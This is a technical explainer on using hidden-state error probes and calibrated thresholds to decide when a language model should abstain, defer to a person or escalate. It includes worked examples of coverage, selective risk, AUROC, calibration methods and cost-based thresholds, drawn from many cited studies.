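# Using internal error predictors to decide when a language model should abstain, defer or escalate

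## What an internal error predictor is and what a gate does with it

Large language models get some answers wrong, and the wrong answers often read as fluently and confidently as the right ones. An internal error predictor is a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, rather than the finished text, to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A gate is the rule that turns this estimate into an action. The simplest gate lets the answer through if the estimate is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains, defers or escalates. This is useful wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, as it often does in medicine or law.

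### One question through the system

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a 52-billion-parameter model a fairly obscure question: "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" This example is easy to follow from prompt to outcome.

The model first processes the prompt, computing a hidden state for each token at each layer. A hidden state is a vector of internal activations that the user never sees. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studied two models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token.

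A probe turns one of these vectors into a probability. Many probes are logistic regressions, which multiply each number in the hidden state h by a weight, add up the products and a constant b, and map the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

p(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w are learned from earlier questions whose answers have already been marked right or wrong. The model has to compute h anyway, so the estimate takes only one extra dot product. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points this out for the system of the same name, which runs small models on local hardware.

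There are two natural moments to take the reading. At the last token of the prompt no answer exists yet, so the probe estimates whether the model is going to get the question right. At the last token of the finished answer, it estimates whether this particular answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues took the early reading, and their predictor gave the model an 18% chance of answering the rodeo question correctly, which is an estimated error of 82%. They then put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the same question. The chance of a correct answer rose to 78%, leaving an estimated error of 22%. (They retrained the whole model along with the classifier, so theirs is not a probe in the purest sense.)

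A gate compares this predictor's output with a threshold, such as 30%. The question with the article attached passes, so the system delivers the answer. The bare question fails, so the system must abstain, defer or escalate. Abstaining means telling the user that it has no answer. Deferring means handing the question to a person, perhaps a librarian. Escalating means passing the question to a more expensive decision-maker, either the same model with more time to reason or a larger model. Deferring is strictly a special case of escalating, since a person is also a more expensive decision-maker, but the separate term is useful because people have limited hours and make mistakes of their own.

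When a query is escalated to another model, the new answer may also be wrong, so a gate has to check it too. The policy in HARISSA lists the available methods of answering from cheapest to most expensive and considers them in that order. If the early reading predicts that a method will fail, the policy skips it without generating anything. Otherwise it generates the answer and takes the late reading. It stops searching if the score is good enough and moves to the next method if not. Once the search ends, the policy either delivers the answer it has or defers to a person.

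### Coverage and the delivered error rate

Two numbers describe a gate at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers itself. The delivered error rate, known in the literature as selective risk, is the share of delivered answers that are wrong.

A model can easily score well on either the share of questions it answers or its accuracy on those questions if the other measure is ignored. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Of all the questions asked, the first model answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% incorrectly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% incorrectly. These figures don't settle which model is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy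 if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, a base error rate of 20%. A gate withholds 70% of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones.

| | Withheld | Delivered | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Right answers | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All answers | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 78%, and 60 of the 780 delivered answers are wrong, a delivered error rate of 7.7%. In general, if b is the base error rate, t the share of wrong answers the gate withholds and f the share of right answers it withholds, then

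delivered error rate = b(1 − t) / [b(1 − t) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

which here is 0.06 / 0.78. Withholding 220 answers at random would have left the rate at about 20%, so the gate is clearly doing something. It also threw away 80 good answers to do it, more than a third of everything it withheld. And there is a trap in the 60 remaining errors: they are 7.7% of delivered answers but only 6% of all questions. Papers report both kinds of figure, so it pays to check the denominator before comparing them.

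These numbers are invented, but they are not wildly optimistic. On MedQA, a set of clinical exam questions, Alkiek and colleagues deferred 8.7% of queries and removed 32% of the wrong answers their system would otherwise have delivered, nearly four times as many as random deferral would remove. The system was right on 85.7% of questions when it answered all of them. This implies that deferral cut the error rate among delivered answers from 14.3% to between 10% and 11%.

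Moving the threshold changes both coverage and the delivered error rate. Plotting the error rate against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which ends at the base error rate at full coverage. For the 1,000 answers above, an uninformative score gives a flat line at 20%. A perfect score gives zero error until coverage reaches 80%, when the correct answers run out, and the error rate then climbs to 20%. The example gate lies between these two, at 78% coverage and 7.7% error. Some papers summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better.

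*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two such curves on 614 answers, one for a score that used only surface features and one for a score that also used a hidden-state probe. At 70% coverage, adding the probe lowered the error rate among delivered answers from 11.6% to 7.4%. At 95% coverage the difference was within noise. This is unsurprising because a gate that withholds one answer in twenty delivers nearly the same set whichever score it uses.

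AUROC measures how well an error score separates wrong answers from right ones without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many papers score confidence instead and compute the probability that the right answer scores higher, which gives the same number. If the score behind the example gate had only two values, "high" for everything withheld and "low" for everything delivered, its AUROC would be 0.80. The wrong answer would score higher in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of pairs, and the 34% of pairs that tie would add another 17 percentage points. The answer probe in HARISSA reached 0.83 on MedQA. AUROC includes neither the base error rate nor the threshold, so readers cannot calculate a delivered error rate from it alone.

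### Good ranking, good calibration and a good decision

A score ranks well if wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. It is well calibrated if its numbers match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the answers with an estimated error of 20% are wrong. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration, often treated as the first step towards a good gate, is neither sufficient nor necessary for one. Of the 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, so a predictor that assigns every answer a 20% chance of error is perfectly calibrated. It is also useless, because a gate can then only deliver every answer or none. A predictor that assigns 2% to every wrong answer and 1% to every right one ranks them perfectly, but a gate with a threshold of 10% will still deliver all 200 errors.

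Milder versions of the second failure occur in practice. Kadavath and colleagues trained their predictor on trivia questions and then tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was better on arithmetic (0.928) than on trivia (0.864), but its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was worse (0.194 against 0.151, where lower is better). Better ranking should, other things equal, have improved the Brier score, so the probabilities must have been poorly calibrated. Adding arithmetic and two other kinds of task to the training data lowered the Brier score on arithmetic to 0.042.

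*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) shows how calibration changes a gate's decisions. Its basic score comes from asking the model whether its own answer is true, so it uses output probabilities rather than hidden states, but the gate works the same way. The researchers graded the gate with a payoff that penalises errors. At the stricter of two settings, a right answer counts as +0.15, a wrong one as −0.85 and an abstention as zero. With raw scores on trivia questions, the gate delivered 71.0% of answers, and 35.7% of those were wrong. The average payoff was −0.075, worse than never answering. They then used 500 labelled examples to convert the scores into calibrated probabilities. This didn't change the order of the answers, and AUROC stayed at 0.779. Coverage fell to 20.2% and the error rate among delivered answers to 23.0%, while the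 payoff rose to +0.024, slightly better than never answering.

Improving the ranking doesn't guarantee a useful gate either. Terven and colleagues trained a selector that raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787 on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, but it still scored worse than a system that never answers. The model got most of those questions wrong, and the calibration came from the trivia set.

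The same threshold can give very different error rates on different models. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) accepted only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Among the accepted answers, the error rate was 1.71% for the best model (15 of 877) and 12.77% for the worst (96 of 752). Choosing a separate threshold for each model helps, but a higher AUROC still doesn't guarantee a better gate. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) compared two models with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.846 on one task, choosing their thresholds by the same rule. The model with the higher AUROC caught 33.9% of the cases it should have rejected, while the other caught 45.0% and made fewer false rejections. Each threshold was based on only 60 labelled cases, so chance may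 explain some of the reversal. Another reason is that AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a gate uses only one. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a withheld one.

### Where the idea comes from

The reject option is much older than language models. C. K. Chow wrote about it in 1957, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimal rejection rule for a pattern-recognition system, which is to refuse a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a cut-off. The rule assumes that the system has the true probabilities, but real systems have only estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, which is an early form of the calibration problem.

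*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted the term selective classification and defined coverage and risk for a pair of functions, one that classifies and one that decides whether to use the result. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied these ideas to deep networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv did not change the trained network and chose only a threshold on its confidence. On the image-recognition test ImageNet, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the network's top five guesses in at most 2% of the cases it answered, while answering almost 60% of all cases. They also noted that, for this purpose, a score only needs to rank cases coherently.

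Two early studies brought the idea to language models, using models that are now several generations old. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would be right. The classifier was very well calibrated on trivia but often poorly calibrated elsewhere. A year later Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model, compared with about 50% for guessing. Asking one of the models directly whether a statement was true, with a few worked examples in the prompt, did little better than guessing. Azaria and Mitchell also proposed what amounts to a gate, in which the system could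 flag a statement that the classifier judges false, or delete it and generate another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later rebuilt their classifier, tested it on altered versions of its statements, and concluded that the truthfulness signal relies on superficial resemblance.

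## Reading the likelihood of error from hidden states

A logistic regression will use anything that separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, including superficial similarities. What a probe measures therefore depends on how its builders collect answers, grade them and choose which hidden states to keep.

### Building a probe

Using a fairly standard method, Alkiek and colleagues divided the MedQA questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. The model answered each question with some reasoning followed by the letter of its chosen option, so grading meant comparing that letter with the answer key. Let the label y be 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Alkiek and colleagues code it the other way round, which only flips the sign of the weights. They took the hidden state from one layer at two positions, the last token of the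 prompt and the last token of the answer.

The probe itself is the logistic regression from the previous section with one addition. Some numbers in a hidden state vary far more than others, so the builder first rescales each one by subtracting its training-set mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation s. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, rescale in the same way. In the formula for p(error), w · h + b then becomes

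w · (h − μ)/s + b

Fitting means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum runs over the training answers and grows quickly when the probe is confident and wrong. The last term penalises large weights. Without this penalty, the regression can fit the training labels perfectly by chance, because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and there may be only a few hundred labelled answers.

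*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* is an extreme case, with 24,576 numbers per answer and, in its smallest experiments, 170 questions. It first compresses the hidden states with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions along which they vary most. Earlier versions of the study compressed a handful of surface features, such as answer length, along with the hidden states. In one data set those features kept only 0.011% of the weight, so a probe meant to combine the two relied almost entirely on the hidden states. The study now compresses only the hidden states and adds the other features afterwards.

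Beyond the early layers, the choice of layer matters fairly little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried ten depths in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. One of their probes reads the hidden state at the end of a factual question and predicts whether the model will answer correctly in at least one of six attempts. In Google's Gemma model, its AUROC was 0.65 an eighth of the way through the layers and 0.93 at three eighths, then stayed between 0.91 and 0.94. The choice of token matters more. For judging whether a statement was true, scoring every token and keeping the highest score gave an AUROC 0.05 to 0.10 lower than scoring only the last token, partly because Sadeghi and Becker had fitted the probe only at the last token.

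Most of the ways to go wrong with an error probe involve how its data are labelled or split. When the looped-model study gave its model 224 tokens to solve each grade-school maths problem, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were solutions cut off by the token limit, and a probe trained on them would partly learn to detect long solutions. An earlier paper on the same model split its data at random even though several rows came from the same source item, so near-copies of the test cases ended up in the training set and inflated the results. Goel and colleagues ran an easy check for this leakage by holding out whole problems, and their AUROC moved by at most 0.003.

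### Before, during and after the answer

A reading taken after the answer should predict errors better than one taken before it, because the hidden state can then reflect the answer as well as the question. In HARISSA, the AUROC was higher after the answer than before it, at 0.83 versus 0.63 on MedQA and 0.92 versus 0.81 on BBH, a collection of general reasoning tasks.

Those figures average over two ways of answering, directly and after a long stretch of reasoning. They also come from a model that Alkiek and colleagues had fine-tuned so that both hidden states would predict correctness better. Anyone who attaches a probe to an unmodified model should expect less, as the AUROCs for direct answers make clear. (MedMCQA is a set of medical entrance-exam questions.)

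| | Question text only | Before answer, unmodified | Before answer, fine-tuned | After answer, unmodified | After answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| MedMCQA | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| BBH | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

The "question text" column shows results for a separate classifier that uses only the words of the question. On MedQA it is barely better than guessing, and the early probe isn't much better. The medical questions this model gets wrong look much like the ones it gets right, and its success depends on whether it has learned the relevant fact. On BBH, the wording shows which questions are difficult.

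The bottom row also has a surprise in it. In the unmodified model, waiting for the answer raised the AUROC on BBH from 0.74 to 0.75, which is next to nothing. Nearly all of the later reading's advantage there came from fine-tuning, which changed the model's accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points. When the model reasoned at length before answering, the picture was different. The unmodified late probe already reached 0.81 on MedQA, and fine-tuning added less than 0.01. (Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

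The early reading takes 0.08 seconds on this model, compared with 9.8 seconds for a direct answer to a MedQA question and 81 seconds for an answer with reasoning, so even a weak early signal can be worth having.

A middle option is to read the model's hidden states while it reasons. The looped-model study tested this on synthetic logic puzzles, using a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for every token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each piece of reasoning, and the test kept only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515, about chance, for the probabilities the model gave to the same tokens. However, hard puzzles go wrong more often than easy ones, so a probe can score well just by recognising a hard puzzle.

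### What the probe picks up

To test how much of the forecast reflected puzzle difficulty, the looped-model study generated 1,164 new puzzles and gave the baseline six facts about each one, including the length of the proof and the number of rules. The baseline's AUROC rose to 0.681, so simple facts about the puzzle predicted errors about as well as the hidden states alone, which reached 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, an increase of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The baseline had some unfair help, because one of the six facts was which option was correct, and no deployed system would know that.

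A gate can use difficulty to predict errors, since hard questions produce more of them. But a probe that measures only difficulty gives every attempt at the same question the same score, so it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one. The study tested for this by comparing the probe's scores for a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The right answer got the better score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, against 52% for the baseline, so the probe was detecting something besides difficulty.

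The probe may be detecting how quickly an answer reaches its conclusion. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the pairs in which the wrong answer did not finish sooner. This difference also shows in the text, where a simple classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probe using the same 48 tokens. On grade-school maths problems, the probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from chance.

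A text classifier has even more information to use once the reasoning is finished. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, collected 144,000 attempts at hard maths problems from each of two reasoning models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe, a small neural network that read the hidden states step by step, predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. Their text baseline used eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked, how long its sentences were and where the final answer appeared. It reached 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe would have to beat the text baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the hidden states, and this one did not. Adding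 the probe to the text baseline did improve the predictions, so the probe was probably not just repeating the text features.

The types of error this probe missed are more worrying for its use in a gate. An error counts as missed here if the probe gave the finished attempt at least a 50% chance of being correct. Subhnil and colleagues restarted each failed attempt from several points and sorted the failures into three types by how often the model recovered. In a capability gap, the model almost never succeeded, even when it started from the beginning. In a near miss, it could still reach the right answer from every point they tested. In the third type, the model could recover until one step made the attempt unrecoverable.

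| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 71.7% | 79.7% |
| One fatal step | 71.4% | 81.5% |
| Near miss | 49.0% | 46.6% |

Capability gaps were also the most common type of error. With this threshold, a gate on the 8B model would stop about half of the near misses, where trying again might have worked, but only a fifth of the capability gaps, which need a stronger model or a person. A stricter threshold would stop more errors of every type, but it would also withhold more correct answers.

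The probe was still well calibrated. This was possible because wrong answers were a minority and calibration depends only on the overall share of errors at each score, regardless of their type.

On the 8B model, the ordinary probe gave a fatal-step failure a higher chance of being correct than a near miss in 76% of comparisons. A second probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained on measured recovery rates for failed attempts, did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the training targets may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the first probe's poor ranking doesn't prove that the hidden states lack the information needed to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

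Finding the fatal step was harder still. On the 4B model, a probe trained for this task predicted a step within two of the fatal one 46.3% of the time. A rule that always guessed a fixed fraction of the way through the steps did so 46.9% of the time, and the probe did not beat it in any of ten runs. The labels for the fatal step come from a small number of restarts, so noise in them may be limiting the probe's accuracy.

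Wagner (2026) argues in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that gates treat two separate problems as one: answering an answerable question wrongly, and answering a question that has no determinate answer or rests on a false assumption. Wagner tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on two data sets, SelfAware and CREPE. SelfAware mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. CREPE contains questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about a quarter of which rest on a false assumption. The AUROCs below are ranges over the five models.

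| Signal | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Hidden state at end of prompt | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Asking the model if it can answer | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Words of the question | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The hidden-state probe's 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that sees only the words gets 0.87 (bottom row). The unanswerable questions in that dataset tend to be philosophical, unlike the answerable ones. CREPE is the better test, since both kinds of question come from the same forum. The probe drops to about 0.7 on CREPE, which is moderate but still the highest score in the column.

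The answerability probe does not predict errors. On SelfAware, it scored wrongly answered questions nearly the same as correctly answered ones. Both groups count as "answerable" in training, so Wagner checked whether the labels had forced this result. When the probe was trained without any wrongly answered questions, it still placed them firmly with the answerable ones. A gate that has to catch both unanswerable questions and wrong answers therefore needs two scores, or at least one score trained on both kinds of failure.

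Goel and colleagues found an even sharper mismatch between what a probe detects and the errors a gate is meant to catch. They gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and silently replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A probe detected the corrupted step with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model, and it also detected kinds of corruption that were absent from its training data. But the same probe's scores predicted whether the corruption would spoil the final answer only about as well as chance (AUROC 0.47–0.53). Goel and colleagues did not report a probe trained on spoiled answers, so a better predictor may be possible. Their result does show that a probe can detect almost perfectly that something is wrong and still be useless for deciding whether to deliver an answer.

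### Probes against other signals

Building a probe requires access to the model's hidden states and a set of graded answers, so anyone who can only query a company's model through an interface can't build one. The alternatives are to use the model's token probabilities, ask it how confident it is, or sample several answers and check whether they agree.

Token probabilities are the obvious baseline because the model already computes them. Alkiek and colleagues compared signals by withholding the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence under each one. On BBH, with a single model, using the answer probe left wrong answers on 4.9% of all questions, compared with 7.6% for sequence likelihood, the probability of the whole answer. The probe left fewer wrong answers in five of six such comparisons, across three sets of questions and two hardware set-ups, and was about one percentage point worse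 in the other. However, the probe had been fine-tuned, and given how much that improved its AUROC on BBH, an off-the-shelf probe might well have a smaller lead.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a probe with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. For each of 4,000 factual questions, they collected the model's most likely answer (the main answer) and five random samples. They looked at questions on which none of the six was correct. They called an error "confident" if at least four samples repeated the main answer, and "uncertain" if at most two did. The entropy of the first answer token separated uncertain errors from confident ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. A probe applied to the question before the model generated any answer scored 0.59 to 0.71. Combining the probe with entropy did not improve on entropy alone in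 any of the three models.

Entropy is good at separating uncertain errors, where the model wavers, from confident errors, which it repeats. That does not make it the better gate, because confident errors are the hardest to catch. With a threshold that flags about 10% of correct answers, entropy flagged between 63% and 88% of the uncertain errors but only 22% to 41% of the confident ones. The probe also flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, but by a smaller margin.

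Sadeghi and Becker trained the probe for a different task, predicting whether any of the six answers would be correct. Across all the questions, it outperformed entropy in two models and matched it in the third. However, the models could say "I don't know", and they did so on between 68% and 92% of the questions without a correct answer, so the probe was largely predicting when the model would abstain on its own. Among wrong answers only, its AUROC for predicting whether the model could produce a correct answer was between 0.61 and 0.64.

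A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but its quality varies enormously. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, the models' confidence scores collapsed to two values at opposite ends of the scale, and answers with the highest confidence were wrong about as often as answers with the lowest. In Wagner's tests, asking a model whether it could answer a question correctly gave an AUROC of 0.88 on SelfAware for Gemma 2 but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models.

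Wagner also tried telling a model to point out false assumptions instead of answering. With this instruction on every question, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises in a sample from CREPE, but it also challenged 57% of the sound questions. In one case, it claimed that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When Wagner used the probe to choose which 35% of questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave 26% and 20%. Using the probe caught fewer false premises than giving the instruction on every question, but a much larger share of the model's challenges were to questions with false premises.

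Measuring agreement among samples is the slow option. In Alkiek and colleagues' tests, taking three answers to each MedQA question instead of one raised the time per question from 9.8 to 29.1 seconds. A more refined version, called semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Avoiding the extra computation of sampling was one of the early motives for probes. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), which Sadeghi and Becker cite as a forerunner of their own work, showed that a probe on the hidden state could substitute for this kind of sampling.

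The looped-model study gives the most direct test of whether a probe still helps once the samples exist. In the abstention result described earlier, adding a hidden-state probe to surface features cut the error rate at 70% coverage from 11.6% to 7.4%, although surface features such as length and token confidence are a weak baseline. The probe read everything up to the line where the model writes its final answer, and in 56% of the answers in one large batch, the reasoning before that line already contained the correct conclusion. The probe was therefore often checking a conclusion rather than forecasting one, which is fine for a gate.

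The study also added the probe that read only the first 48 tokens to a much stronger baseline. This baseline used how many of the other three sampled answers agreed with each answer, the length, probability and entropy of each finished answer, and the facts about the question. Adding the probe changed the area under the risk-coverage curve by −0.0004 on the puzzles and +0.0004 on grade-school maths, and both intervals included zero. The study did not test agreement by itself, so the other features may account for some of the baseline's strength.

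The early probe contained some information that agreement lacked. Among puzzle answers that every other readable sample agreed with, it separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong, so it could catch few additional errors. Its main advantage is that it gives an estimate after 48 tokens of one answer, while the agreement baseline needs four complete answers.

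## Calibrating the score and setting the threshold

A probe's output looks like a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but it is often much too close to one end or the other. A probe that has overfitted its training data also gives near-certain scores to new answers. This does little harm if the gate only ranks answers, but matters a great deal if the gate withholds every answer whose predicted chance of error is above 5%.

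### From a raw score to a probability

The usual way to correct the scores is to keep the probe fixed and fit a much smaller function on the calibration set. Its input is z = w · h + b, the sum that the probe computes before applying σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) to get a score between 0 and 1. A z of 0 corresponds to a predicted 50% chance of error.

Temperature scaling divides z by a constant T:

p = σ(z / T)

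A T above 1 pulls every estimate towards 50%. With T = 1.58, for example, 3% becomes 10% and 97% becomes 90%. An estimate of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't fix a probe that overestimates the risk of every answer.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

p = σ(αz + β)

This is just a logistic regression with a single input. Terven and colleagues used it to calibrate their scores on trivia questions.

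Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk of error never falls as the score rises. It sorts the calibration answers by score, and wherever the error rate falls as the score rises, it merges the neighbouring answers and assigns them their average error rate. Suppose six answers, ordered from the lowest error score to the highest, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. The third and fourth are out of order, so they share an estimate of 50%, and the six probabilities are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. The method can fit a rising curve of any shape, but here it estimates zero risk for a whole range of scores from only two answers.

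Temperature and Platt scaling keep the answers in the same order when T and α are positive, so the AUROC doesn't change. Isotonic regression creates ties, and no threshold can split a tied group. Alkiek and colleagues calibrated their probes with isotonic regression, and their curve of wrong answers against the share deferred ends early because the answer probe's estimates take few distinct values.

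When labels are few, Platt scaling may do better than isotonic regression because it is less flexible. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models to judge whether a given answer to a medical question was correct, then fitted both calibration methods on about 100 held-out cases. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.341 before calibration, 0.135 after Platt scaling and 0.234 after isotonic regression, which probably overfit.

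The two methods performed more similarly in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), which tested them on maths questions. One of its scores was the probability that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave to its own answer being true. For that score, isotonic regression left the smaller gap on two sets of questions and Platt scaling on the third. The fitted α was between 0.53 and 0.57 on all three sets, but β ranged from −1.74 to 0.48, so the odds of being right at the same raw score could differ by a factor of about nine between sets.

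A few hundred labels can be enough to build a useful gate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, again using the model's estimate of how likely its own answer was to be true. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right was above 75%.

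| Labelled questions used for calibration | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| None | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

With 100 labels, the gate did slightly worse than never answering, which scores zero. When Moon raised the penalty for a wrong answer to 9, so that answering was worthwhile only with at least a 90% chance of being right, the gate scored −0.016 even with all 2,540 labels. Only about 3% of the training questions had an estimate that high, so there was little data in the range where the gate should answer.

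The choice of probe and training method affects calibration too. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 600 examples each, and logistic regression was better calibrated than small neural networks in every domain. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes on models that were grading other models' answers, minimising the Brier score directly. The gaps between predicted and observed frequencies ranged from 0.018 to 0.075.

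### Measuring calibration near the threshold

In symbols, with p for the predicted probability of error and y for the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), the Brier score of N answers is

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The "gap" quoted above is a different measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N answers into bins by predicted probability, often ten bins of equal width, and averages the mismatch over the bins:

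ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average prediction in bin k − share wrong in bin k|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k. Mishra and colleagues note that an ECE below 0.05 conventionally counts as good calibration.

Both measures average over all answers, so they can miss a serious problem among the few answers that a strict gate delivers. Suppose a probe gives 900 answers a 20% risk, and 180 of them are wrong, as predicted. It gives another 100 answers a 3% risk, but ten of those are wrong. The ECE is 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007, which looks very good. The Brier score is 0.1535, and it would have been 0.1530 if the probe had correctly reported 10% for those 100 answers. But a gate with a threshold of 5% delivers only those 100 answers, and their error rate is more than three times the predicted 3%.

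A large calibration error can be just as misleading. If the same probe gave the other 900 answers a 40% risk, the ECE would rise to 0.187, but the gate would make the same decisions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) points out that miscalibration causes no loss when the predicted and true frequencies lie on the same side of the threshold. The ECE sets an upper bound on the loss from trusting the probabilities, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes that bound as loose.

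A more useful check looks only at the answers the gate would deliver and compares the predicted number of errors with the actual number. In the example, 3 errors were predicted and 10 were found. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes a general version called cutoff calibration error, which is the largest gap between predicted and actual errors over any interval of scores, as a share of all answers. It therefore covers any threshold a user picks later.

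Pooling different kinds of question can also hide calibration errors, because overestimates on one kind cancel underestimates on another. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, rescaled the confidence scores of two commercial models on a mix of tasks that included fact-checking and spotting deception. Rescaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) for the mix, but the ECE within individual datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18.

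The Brier score also depends on how often the model is wrong. A predictor that gives every answer the base error rate b scores b(1 − b), which is 0.16 when 20% of answers are wrong and 0.02 when 2% are, although in neither case can it tell right answers from wrong ones. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, report that the Brier score of their hidden-state probe improved from 0.157 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 on one with 14 billion. Accuracy on one of the test sets also rose, from 76.5% for the smaller model to 88.5% for the larger. That rise alone would improve the base-rate predictor's score from 0.18 to 0.10, so the probe's better score may be due more to the larger model's accuracy than to the probe itself.

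If the order of the answers stays the same, only better calibration can improve the Brier score. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, Platt scaling cut the score from 0.314 to 0.189 in this way. But a well-calibrated gate may still deliver almost no answers. The gate in this experiment had a reported coverage of 20.2%, which is an average over two thresholds. It delivered 40.2% of the answers when it required a 65% chance of being right, but only two out of 2,000 when it required 85%. A separately trained selector, which ranked the answers better, delivered 20.9% at the stricter threshold, with an error rate of 11.3%.

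### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that a wrong delivered answer costs C, withholding an answer costs c, and delivering a right answer costs nothing. If the probability of error is p, delivering the answer costs pC on average. Withholding is therefore cheaper when

pC > c, or p > c/C

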